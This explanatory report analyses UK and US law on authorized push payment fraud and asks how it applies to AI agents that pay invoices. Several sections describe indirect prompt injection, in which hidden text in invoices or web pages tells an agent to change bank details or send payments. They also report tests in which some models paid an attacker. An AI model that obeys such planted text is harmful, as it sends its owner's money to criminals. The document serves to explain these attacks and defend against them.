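# Authorized push payment fraud as a model for manipulated AI agents

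## How payment scams work, and how an AI agent can fall for one

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives an account holder into sending money to an account the criminal controls. Nobody steals a card or breaks into the victim's account. The payment is called "authorized" because the victim instructed the bank to make it, even though they were deceived, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023) explains in summarizing a UK Supreme Court ruling. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Since October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to refund most consumer victims.

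Some AI systems can pay bills and buy things without a person approving each payment, and a criminal can deceive one with text hidden in an invoice or a web page. The bank then receives an instruction to pay an existing account, sent through a channel its customer set up, just as it does when a criminal deceives a person.

### Push payments, and why they are hard to recall

In a push payment, such as a bank transfer, the payer tells a bank to send money to another account. In a pull payment, such as a direct debit, the payee collects the money with permission the payer gave beforehand. Card payments are also pull payments, though less obviously. According to the payment company GoCardless, a customer who presents a card gives the seller only the information needed to draw the funds, which the seller usually does one to three days later.

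Push payments can be automatic. A standing order repeats a transfer on a schedule, and PXP's *Push Payments*, a glossary entry from another payment company, classes it as a push payment that the payer authorized by rule in advance. An AI agent with permission to pay invoices goes much further, because software also fills in the amount and the destination.

The sender of a push payment chooses where the money goes, so a criminal needs to do little more than change the sender's mind about the destination. In a formal complaint to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, the consumer group Which? (2016) argued that the parties best placed to manage the risk of paying a scammer this way did not bear it.

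Most APP fraud in the UK goes through Faster Payments, a system that has moved money between UK accounts around the clock since 2008. Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), the operator's guide for firms that want to join, describes the steps. The payer supplies a name, a sort code (which identifies the payee's bank or branch) and an account number. The sending firm, which holds the payer's account, submits the payment to the central system. The receiving firm, which holds the payee's account, accepts or rejects it within seconds, and the sending firm tells the customer the result within 15 seconds. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) reports that only 0.2% of these payments were rejected over a 21-month period.

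Nobody can revoke or recall a Faster Payment once it has entered the central system. The receiving firm credits the payee at once. The Global Treasurer's *Benefits for beneficiaries* (2018) points out that the firm cannot then remove the money without the payee's permission. The same is true of payments through Bacs, an older UK system, but those take days to arrive rather than seconds. Ulster Bank's *Can I recall or cancel a duplicate Faster Payment?* advises customers to ask the payee for the money back, which is sensible after an accidental double payment but useless against a thief.

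When a customer sends money by mistake, banks follow an industry procedure called Credit Payment Recovery, according to *How Faster Payments work*, Pay.UK's public explanation. A receiving firm that discovers a fraud before it has released the funds can also send them back as a new payment. It is therefore worth trying to recover the money quickly, and the UK Supreme Court left one victim free to claim that her bank had not tried promptly enough.

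### One scam from start to finish

In invoice fraud, criminals break into or imitate the email account of a supplier or an executive to redirect payments or change bank details, according to advice from Australia's cyber security agency reported in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*. They often target small businesses, where approvals and account changes tend to rely on trust and email, without an independent check. They can also work in bulk. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and asked its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and a fake conversation between the executive and a supplier, and the templates showed signs of generative AI.

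Suppose the target is a bookkeeper who expects an invoice from a regular supplier. The invoice arrives, looks right, and includes a note that the supplier has changed banks. The bookkeeper logs in, types the new account number and sends the money.

The payment passes every routine check. The right person logs in with the right credentials, and the account holds enough money. Pay.UK expects the receiving firm to confirm, at a minimum, that the destination account exists and can accept credits, and the criminal's account meets both conditions. Pay.UK relies on the payer to check the sort code and account number carefully before sending, but the bookkeeper may carefully check them against the criminal's email.

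Faster Payments does not require fraud checks. Each payment firm applies its own and may hold a small percentage of payments for investigation, but an ordinary sum on an ordinary invoice gives it little reason for suspicion. A separate service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account can catch some of these fraudulent payments. The other checks cover the payer's identity, the balance and whether the destination account exists. They miss the fraud because the criminal has lied only about whose account it is.

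The money goes to a mule account, which someone uses to receive or pass on stolen money, often on another person's behalf. From there it moves again. Frontier Economics uses the term "second-generation mule" for an account that receives money from another mule account rather than directly from the victim. If the criminal uses Faster Payments for these onward transfers, each is as quick and as hard to recall as the first, and the victim's bank has more transfers to trace. Some criminals also add an earlier step by persuading the victim to move the money to the victim's own account at a second firm, and then out of that one.

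The bookkeeper may not notice the scam until the real supplier asks why the invoice is still unpaid, perhaps weeks later. Because of delays like this, some victims of scams from the refund rule's first year had not yet reported them when Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, two months after that year ended. The data therefore did not include every scam from that year.

### Agents that pay

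A paying agent is an AI system that can start or complete payments for a person or business without approval for each one. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue any text it is given.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, uses a similar definition. It covers software that holds money or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, and deals with outside systems, all without human approval of each transaction. It excludes chatbots that only advise, tools that wait for a person to confirm, and trading bots that follow fixed rules. The survey also grades agents by autonomy. At Level 0, people take every action. At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2, the agent has broad discretion within a policy,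 with periodic human review. At Level 3, people set only the goals and constraints.

Agents already spend real money. The payment company Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, wrote the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets an agent pay for data and software services as it uses them. The protocol was in live use by early 2026, and Mao and colleagues judged it the most operationally mature of those they examined. According to Disrupts' *AI agents get wallets as rogue behaviour warnings mount*, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers agents wallets that hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Tempo also settles in stablecoins, so neither product puts an agent on Faster Payments.

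Arzu Abbasova distinguishes between consulting an AI system and letting it act, in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank. Consulting one also carries risks. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, its new owner took down its website, and fraudsters put up copies to lure people looking for the old one. By June, ChatGPT was listing some of these copies when people asked it shopping questions, according to Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams. A shopper who follows such a link can still look at the site and decide not to buy, but when an agent does the buying, no person checks the site first.

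### How hidden text becomes an instruction

An attacker can deceive an AI agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls the attack direct when the attacker types into the chat box, and indirect when the instructions are in a web page, document or email that the model reads. Invoice fraud uses the indirect form. The criminal has no access to the victim's agent and only needs the agent to read a document containing the instructions.

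This works because of how a language model takes in text. David C's December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains it by comparison with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form that should hold, say, a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

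A language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the text of the invoice as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from everything that came before. A sentence in the invoice that reads like an instruction can therefore shift the prediction, just as a sentence from the owner can. Developers can mark off the untrusted text or train the model to give real instructions priority. These measures make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but nothing inside the model enforces that priority. David C thinks that developers may never be able to shut out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can steer into misusing its own authority.

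Criminals have begun to try this with invoices. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example from the security firm Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, changing a supplier's payment details. A person still makes the transfer in this case, but relies on a corrupted summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

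Later that month Sublime Security, another security firm, reported an invoice fraud campaign with hidden text injected into the emails for any agent that might summarize or act on them. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the invoices were for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. They offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, to hurry the human reader.

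Whether an agent pays depends a good deal on the model. The security firm Zscaler found a website that posed as documentation for a programming library, with instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler then ran its own agent against the site with 26 language models, and four of them made the payment. The test covered only one trap in one company's sandbox, and it does not measure the rate of real losses.

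Zscaler's other test may matter more for invoices. It used a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank, but none did when they could compare it with the genuine site. A business can usually make a similar comparison for a regular supplier, using the bank details from its last payment.

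### The £960 invoice

In a hypothetical example from Abbasova's RUSI commentary, a microbusiness lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails the business a £960 invoice in the name of a regular supplier, with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details. The agent follows the text and transfers the money. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment. This report adds the £960 figure and the regular supplier to the original example, so that the invoice falls under the limit and the payment has a genuine intended recipient.

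The agent in this example has limited autonomy. It can make only one type of payment, up to a strict limit, and leaves larger sums to its owner. That puts it close to Level 1 on the scale that Mao and colleagues use. Their survey is mainly about Levels 2 and 3, where they see qualitatively new risks, but the fraudster here doesn't need an agent with that much autonomy.

The agent's transfer looks much like the bookkeeper's to the two payment firms. The agent uses access that the owner gave it, the account has the funds, and the destination exists. The £960 reaches a mule account within seconds, and the owner finds out when the supplier chases the bill. The deception is different, because the criminal had to tell the bookkeeper a story about a change of banks, and a bookkeeper who found it odd could have telephoned the supplier. The agent received text that no person would see, so an owner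 who opens the invoice afterwards may find nothing wrong with it.

UK payment rules assume that a person decides to pay, so, as Abbasova points out, it is unclear whether the owner authorized this payment and whether the refund rule for deceived consumers covers it. Banks, regulators and courts have spent years working out how to protect people who are tricked into sending money to criminals, and who should bear the loss when protection fails. How much of what they have learned applies to AI agents?

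## When a payment counts as authorized

A fraud victim's ability to recover money from a bank has traditionally depended on whether the victim authorized the payment. Banks must normally refund payments that their customers did not authorize. Customers whom criminals tricked into paying had no general legal right to a refund, so the UK created a separate refund rule for APP fraud. A payment by a manipulated AI agent does not clearly belong to either group.

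### Consent in UK law

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. Payers can consent to a single payment or a series of payments, and can do so in advance. They must give consent in the form, and by the procedure, agreed with the payment firm. For a bank transfer, that might mean logging in to an app and confirming with a fingerprint. Payers can withdraw consent to a series at any time, after which later payments in the series are not authorized.

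Regulation 67 does not require the payer to review each payment, so an agent that pays invoices could rely on advance consent, as a standing order does. But it contains no rule on how precisely the payer must define a series of payments, and an agent's owner might describe the series only as "routine invoices". A court would have to decide whether such a loose permission covers a payment the owner would never knowingly have made.

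The payer can also consent through a payment initiation service, in which a regulated company sends payment instructions to the payer's bank. Regulation 69 requires the payer's explicit consent. The bank must then treat the instruction like one that came directly from the payer, unless it has objective reasons not to. A company that offers AI agents that make payments could connect to UK bank accounts this way without holding the payer's password.

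If the customer did not consent to a payment, regulation 76 requires the payment firm to refund the money by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The firm can hold the customer responsible for up to £35 in some cases, such as the theft of a card. It can refuse a refund altogether if the customer acted fraudulently, or failed to protect their login details, deliberately or through gross negligence. Gross negligence means more than ordinary carelessness. The preamble to the EU directive from which the UK took these rules gives the example of someone who keeps payment credentials beside the card in a form that anyone could read.

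The firm also has to produce evidence. Under regulation 75, a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment or was grossly negligent. This helps a customer when a thief uses their password, because the firm's records of the theft may look the same as those of an ordinary payment.

A payment still counts as authorized if the customer made it because of a lie. Under Regulation 67, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it, whatever their reasons. A bookkeeper tricked into sending money to a criminal's account is wrong about who owns the account, but still intends the bank to send that sum to that account number. Under Regulation 90, a firm that pays the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly, even if the number belongs to the wrong person. General contract law leads to a similar result.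 A person can often undo a transaction with someone who deceived them, but the bank deceived no one and only followed an instruction.

### Philipp v Barclays

The UK Supreme Court considered how far a bank must protect a deceived customer in *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, decided in July 2023. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp that she urgently needed to move money into "safe accounts", according to Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023), a summary by her barristers' chambers. She told Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments from her current account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays did so, and the money was lost.

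Mrs Philipp did not deny giving the instructions, but argued that Barclays should have refused to follow them if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was the victim of a fraud. The UK Supreme Court case page lists two alleged breaches of duty: making the payments, and failing to take adequate steps to recover them once the fraud was discovered. At Barclays' request, the High Court dismissed the claim without a trial. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision, and Barclays appealed. Since there had been no trial, the Supreme Court had to decide only whether such a duty could exist, not whether the bank's staff should have spotted this fraud.

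Both sides based their arguments on the Quincecare duty. It is named after an older case in which the chairman of a company called Quincecare borrowed money from Barclays in the company's name and stole most of it. The judge, Mr Justice Steyn, said that a bank must not carry out a payment while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the instruction is an attempt to steal from its customer. In 2019 the Supreme Court held the investment bank Daiwa liable under this duty for paying out about $204 million on the instructions of a director who was stealing from his own company. Mrs Philipp wanted the courts to apply the duty when a customer gives the instruction herself, and the Court of Appeal had accepted that they could.

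Lord Leggatt, who wrote the Supreme Court's only judgment in the case, began with the contract between a bank and its customer. If a customer has money in a current account and tells the bank to make a payment, the bank must make it, and it is not the bank's job to decide whether the payment is wise. He called the duty to pay "strict" in a passage quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023).

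A bank must also use reasonable care and skill, and Mrs Philipp argued that a careful bank would have stopped her payments. Gliddon, Ritchie and Davies (2023) note in *Case Law Update* that the judgment clarifies that this duty applies to how a bank carries out its customer's wishes, for example when an instruction is ambiguous or when the bank has reason to doubt that it really comes from the customer. The duty does not allow a bank to override a clear instruction that the customer has undoubtedly given. The Court of Appeal had decided otherwise, and One Essex Court's *Supreme Court allows appeal in Philipp v Barclays Bank* reports that Lord Leggatt called its decision "inconsistent with first principles of banking law".

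Lord Leggatt then gave the Quincecare duty a new explanation. Mr Justice Steyn had seen a conflict between the bank's duty to obey instructions and its duty to take care, and had tried to balance them. Lord Leggatt thought this reasoning "flawed at each stage", because the two duties do not conflict. The older cases all involved an agent, in the legal sense of a person who acts for someone else. Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* describes Lord Leggatt's account of the duty as an application of ordinary agency law.

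That account depends on two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the customer has agreed the agent may do. An agent has apparent authority when the customer has led others to believe that the agent may act, even if the customer has privately set a limit. A company does not authorize its director to steal from it, so a director who orders a payment to steal the money has no actual authority. The bank can usually still rely on the director's apparent authority unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the theft, in which case it must check with the company before paying. If it pays without checking and the company had not authorized the payment, the company can hold the bank liable for the loss.

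Mrs Philipp gave the payment instructions herself, not through an agent, so Barclays had no reason to ask whether she had authorized them, and her main claim failed. Only her claim over the bank's slow attempt to recover the money could go ahead, according to Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*.

### Could the Quincecare duty cover software?

An AI agent that pays a business's bills acts on the business's behalf. If the law treated that software like a human agent, a bank with good reason to suspect the agent's instructions might have to check them with the business.

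The main obstacle is that software is not a legal person, so it cannot enter a contract, own anything or owe loyalty to its user. In a 2007 tax case about insurance software, the High Court took the view that an automated system cannot be an agent in law, because an agent needs a mind. On that view, a paying agent is a tool, and any instruction it sends to the bank is the owner's own. The bank would then owe the owner the same strict duty to pay that Barclays owed Mrs Philipp.

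Courts have some experience tracing the actions of software back to people. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated trades on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate. To decide what the trading company knew about the mistaken prices, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. They could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behavior followed from the programmer's choices. This works less well for a language model, because nobody at the business chose, or could easily have foreseen, that a particular hidden sentence in an invoice would lead the agent to pay a criminal.

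The owner of a manipulated agent could ask a court to apply Lord Leggatt's reasoning by analogy. That reasoning depends on whether the instruction had the customer's authority and whether the bank had reason to doubt it. A court could ask both questions about an instruction from software without deciding that software is a person. Young (2023), in *Supreme authority*, considers the discussion of authority in *Philipp* arguably more interesting than the better-known ruling on the bank's duty of care. That discussion is also the part of the judgment that matters most for agents that make payments.

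But even winning this point completely might not help the owner of an agent that has followed hidden text. The director in a Quincecare case loses authority by being dishonest. An agent that has followed a fraudster's text is more like an honest bookkeeper who has believed a fake invoice. The employer gave the bookkeeper the job of paying invoices, and the bookkeeper was trying to do it. A court that treated the agent exactly like a human employee could therefore conclude that the agent had acted within its authority.

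The owner would probably do better to argue that the criminal sent the payment order, using the agent much as a thief uses a stolen password, and that the owner never consented to it. The bank would reply that the criminal never had access to the account, and that the owner chose to connect software that can mistake the contents of a document for an instruction. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and neither *Philipp* nor the 2017 regulations settle which one should determine whether the payment was authorized.

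The Quincecare duty also applies only if the bank has reasonable grounds for suspicion. A £960 payment that resembles many earlier ones gives the bank none. A duty to check suspicious instructions would therefore be more useful to a business whose agent suddenly tried to empty its account.

### Four payments compared

The microbusiness from the earlier example lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. Suppose first that a thief steals the owner's login details and sends £960 from the account. The owner has not consented, so the bank must refund the payment unless it can show that the owner acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But if the thief found the password in the agent's settings, the bank might argue that the owner was grossly negligent in storing it there, particularly if the bank had warned against it.

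If the owner reads the fake invoice and makes the transfer personally, the payment is authorized, so the 2017 regulations give the owner no refund. *Philipp* also rules out a claim that the bank should have refused to pay. Any refund has to come from the separate rule for APP fraud, which has its own definition of a scam.

Now suppose the agent has a £1,000 limit but pays a £4,000 invoice. Whether the payment counts as authorized depends largely on whether the bank knew about the limit. Regulation 71 allows a customer and a payment firm to agree on a spending limit for a particular means of payment. If the bank had agreed to one and let the £4,000 through, it could hardly claim that the owner had consented. If the limit existed only in the agent's own settings, the bank would argue that the owner had given the agent full access to the account and never mentioned a limit.

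That is an argument from apparent authority, so here the bank would benefit from treating software as an agent. The owner could answer that regulation 67 requires the payer's consent, and that the payer consented to nothing above £1,000. The wording of the regulation supports the owner. The bank's argument relies on a well-established principle of agency law, but that law may not apply to software.

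In the remaining case, the agent stays within its limit and sends £960 to the criminal's account. The owner's position is weaker because the payment is of the permitted type and size. The owner can argue that the permission covered only invoices from real suppliers. But the owner may have given that instruction only to the agent, and the bank knows only what the owner arranged with it. If that arrangement included a list of approved accounts, a payment to any other account falls outside it. If it included only a ceiling of £1,000, the bank can reasonably say that the owner consented to whatever the agent sent below that amount. A signed record of the permission could show which arrangement the owner had agreed to, but it would not make a vague permission more precise.

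### Unauthorized transfers in US law

In the United States, the main protection for consumers is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost card or stolen password within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. A later report can raise that to $500, and a consumer who ignores a fraudulent transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that. Unlike in the UK, even extreme carelessness does not increase the consumer's liability.

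As in the UK, a consumer who is tricked into making a transfer generally gets no refund under these rules, because they initiated it themselves. Regulation E also has an exclusion that the UK regulations lack. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to an account, including a username and password.

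The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exclusion to a family member or coworker who has permission to use the account and exceeds that permission. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they notify the bank. So if a parent gives an adult child a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and the child withdraws $500, the parent bears the loss. But if a thief tricks the parent into revealing the card's PIN, the thief's transfers are unauthorized, because the commentary does not treat access obtained by fraud as access the consumer gave.

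A consumer who gives an AI agent a bank password closely resembles the parent. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability to the customer under Regulation E. US law therefore seems to give a clearer answer than UK law when an agent exceeds its spending limit, but that answer is worse for the customer.

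Whether the exclusion applies is arguable, because it covers a transfer by a *person* who received access, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, the consumer has arguably given that company access, and the exclusion applies. If the consumer runs the agent on a home computer, no other person has received access. The bank could then say that the consumer made the transfer with a tool, so it was not unauthorized. The consumer could say that the fraudster who wrote the hidden text initiated the transfer, without authority and without receiving the password. The same disagreement exists in the UK, but the result there depends on different legal wording.

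Regulation E would not cover the microbusiness, because it protects only people who hold accounts for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers fall under state commercial law, which generally lets a bank charge the customer for a fraudulent payment if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

### US banks shut out outside agents

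In October 2026, several large US banks began to keep other companies' agents out of their customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's position on an earnings call on October 13. According to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026), Dimon said that unrestricted access would expose the bank and its clients to unacceptable risks. The bank's controls apply to some services that collect a customer's login details and sign in as the customer.

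Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Customers can still let certain data-sharing companies view their account information, so an agent might be able to read a balance but not spend it. Bank of America said on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that agents authorize. It also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

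These concerns are reasonable, but there is less public evidence that agents have already caused harm. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Even if it is correct, it would not show that criminals had manipulated the agents, which may have exceeded their instructions through an ordinary mistake.

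The banks also have a commercial interest. Albu reports that lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit customers but cost the banks money. In *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the new terms, Colliander (2026) notes that the banks are also building their own AI assistants. The security concerns may still be valid, but a bank would want to block outside agents whether it was worried about fraud or about losing deposits.

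UK banks have less freedom to do the same. They can deny a regulated payment initiation service access only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access, so a fear of losing deposits would not qualify.

### The customer pays for the agent's mistakes

The banks' contracts also cover AI agents. JPMorgan Chase added such terms months before it announced its restrictions. Under its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, customers who let an AI agent use their login details authorize every transaction it makes. The bank may treat the agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and as evidence of the customer's authorization. It does not have to investigate whether the instructions are valid.

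Customers are also responsible if the agent misunderstands them, does something unintended or exceeds the authority they gave it. They must monitor what it does, because the bank does not promise to check whether its transactions are predictable or appropriate. If they withdraw the agent's permission, they must keep proof that they did so in time and show it to the bank on request. Elsewhere in the agreement, the bank explains that it reviews transfers for fraud, but those reviews do not shift responsibility back to the bank.

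Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website, agents must identify themselves as AI at all times, label their traffic, and answer truthfully if the bank checks whether they are human. These conditions would help the bank tell an agent's payments from a person's, which could make a manipulated agent easier to spot. If the bank fails to spot one, the customer bears the loss under the contract.

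In an updated user agreement, Citi warned customers against using outside agents, PYMNTS reported on November 20 in *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). According to Collins's summary of the banks' message in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026), customers are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. In its summary of them, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you", and that it may block some tools. The agreement itself appears firmer. In *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal (2026) quotes a clause under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". If that quotation is accurate, the bank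 does not need to decide case by case whether the customer authorized an agent's instructions.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Its May 2026 agreement lets customers appoint a delegate, such as a relative or employee, to use their accounts. The customer authorizes everything the delegate does, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", and is solely responsible for them unless the law prohibits this. That responsibility ends once the customer has told the bank that the delegate no longer has permission and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

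The rule makes more sense for a human delegate than for an AI agent. A customer can choose a trustworthy relative and sue a delegate who steals, but cannot sue software and has little way of judging how easily a hidden instruction could mislead it. The company that sells the agent is better placed to judge this, but it is not a party to the bank's contract with the customer.

A bank may also have little power to change the outcome by contract. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not allow consumers to sign away the rights it gives them, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. If a transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E, a clause that deems it authorized should not change that. The same objection applies to a clause that treats the agent's instruction as evidence of consent, if the bank uses it to avoid proving anything else.

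The banks' best argument is that the new terms take no protection away from customers, because Regulation E already excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a password. This is persuasive when a company runs the agent with the customer's password, but less so when the agent runs on the customer's own computer or a criminal has manipulated it. Both banks' agreements also allow that the law may override them. JPMorgan Chase limits its liability only as far as the law permits, and its terms do not remove any legal duty it has to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

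Courts may rarely get to decide who is right. Both banks require arbitration for most disputes over their online services and bar class actions. JPMorgan Chase customers can opt out of arbitration, but only within 60 days of accepting the agreement, which for many will be long before an agent loses their money. State authorities can act without a customer bringing a case, and California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

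## Redirected payments and dishonest payees

A criminal can obtain a push payment by lying about where the money will go, as in a fake invoice with new bank details. A criminal can also use the account the payer expects and lie about what the payer will get in return, like a seller who takes payment for a phone that does not exist. UK law treats both payers as having consented, and both are victims of APP fraud. But the two lies call for different defenses, because checking the account number against last month's invoice would expose the fake invoice but not the dishonest seller, whose account number is correct.

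### How UK Finance defines the two kinds

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a source of yearly figures from the trade body for UK banks and payment firms, divides APP fraud into redirected payments and dishonest payees. In a redirected payment, which UK Finance calls "malicious redirection", the payer intends to pay a legitimate payee, but a criminal's actions lead them to pay the criminal instead. For example, a home buyer means to send a deposit to a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. A dishonest payee, or "malicious payee", is someone the payer did mean to pay, for what seemed a legitimate purpose, and who then cheats them.

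Each kind covers four types of scam. The redirected payments are:

- invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal interferes with the payment of a real bill (a "mandate" here is an ordinary payment instruction, not a signed record of what an agent may buy);
- CEO scams, in which the criminal poses as a senior executive of the victim's organization;
- impersonation of police or bank staff;
- impersonation of other bodies, such as a utility company or a government department.

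Dishonest payees run purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams. In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a fee or deposit to get something worth much more, such as an inheritance or a car, which never arrives.

A payment was redirected if the money went to someone other than the person the payer meant to pay. If it went to the intended person, it was fraud only if that person lied. A seller who meant to deliver and then went bankrupt did not commit fraud, although the buyer may not be able to tell the difference for some time.

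### Cases that are hard to classify

UK Finance describes a dishonest payee as "correctly identified", which is an odd description of a romance scammer with a fake profile. The victim does not know the scammer's real name, but they meant to pay the person they had been talking to, and that person got the money. Someone who pays a caller posing as the tax office has also paid the person they were talking to, yet UK Finance counts this as redirection. The difference seems to be that the tax office exists and the victim meant to pay it. A romance scammer posing as a real celebrity would fit both definitions.

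CEO scams can be hard to classify as either redirected payments or payments to dishonest payees. Some of the fake emails ask for a change to a supplier's bank details, which is plainly redirection. Others ask for an urgent payment to a new account, such as that of a consultancy no one in the finance team has heard of. The money then goes where the bookkeeper meant to send it, but the bookkeeper was deceived about who ordered the payment. Prompt injection often works in the same way, because the hidden text takes the place of an instruction from the agent's owner.

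The copycat Russell & Bromley shops are harder still to classify. A shopper who orders boots from one of them believes the money is going to the real brand, which makes this a redirected payment. But the shopper has also paid for goods that will never arrive, which fits UK Finance's definition of a purchase scam. UK Finance does not say in its report which category copycat shops belong to. A victim is likely to tell the bank that the boots never came, so the bank may well record a purchase scam.

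For prevention, a copycat shop has more in common with redirection, because anyone with a reliable record of the brand's real web address can see that the copy's address is different. A shop that trades under its own name and never delivers would pass that check. But the original Russell & Bromley site was already offline, so a shopper who looked for it would have found no site to compare with the copy.

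Some of these losses may not be APP fraud. If the shopper pays by card, the seller pulls the money, so the loss is not in the APP figures. The copycat sites also steal buyers' payment details, according to TechSpot. A criminal who later spends with a stolen card number commits unauthorized fraud. One fake shop could therefore add to several fraud totals.

UK Finance also describes a dishonest seller whose customer may lose nothing. The seller advertises a discounted product through a fake social media profile, takes the customer's money, and buys the product from a genuine shop with someone else's stolen card details. The loss then appears under card fraud.

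AI agents add a difficulty because the owner may not have chosen a payee. In the £960 invoice example, the owner wanted the agent to pay a regular supplier, so the payment was redirected. But if the owner asks an agent to buy a printer for under £200, the owner has no particular seller in mind. Whichever seller the agent picks is the intended payee, and if the printer never arrives, the seller was dishonest. As owners give their agents more freedom to choose sellers, a larger share of the resulting fraud will involve dishonest payees, even if criminals don't change their methods.

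### UK losses in 2025

UK victims lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, and dishonest payees took about £437 million (76%) of it. The table gives UK Finance's figures for each type of scam and subtotals calculated from them.

| Scam type | Losses | Change from 2024 | Cases | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redirected payments** | **£139.3m** | **−13%** | **26,953** | **68%** |
| Invoice and mandate | £41.3m | −4% | 2,305 | 48% |
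| CEO | £5.6m | −53% | 197 | 20% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £55.5m | −18% | 6,016 | 80% |
| Other impersonation | £36.9m | −1% | 18,435 | 80% |
| **Dishonest payees** | **£437.2m** | **+35%** | **221,117** | **59%** |
| Purchase | £118.1m | +20% | 175,809 | 78% |
| Investment | £221.5m | +40% | 14,893 | 48% |
| Romance | £39.2m | +23% | 6,335 | 67% |
| Advance fee | £58.4m | +65% | 24,080 | 60% |
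| **All APP fraud** | **£576.4m** | **+19%** | **248,070** | **61%** |

These figures cover frauds that payment firms confirmed in 2025, not payments that victims made in 2025. The two can be years apart in investment and romance scams, because some victims take that long to realize what has happened. Each case is one defrauded account rather than one person. The losses include money that victims later got back.

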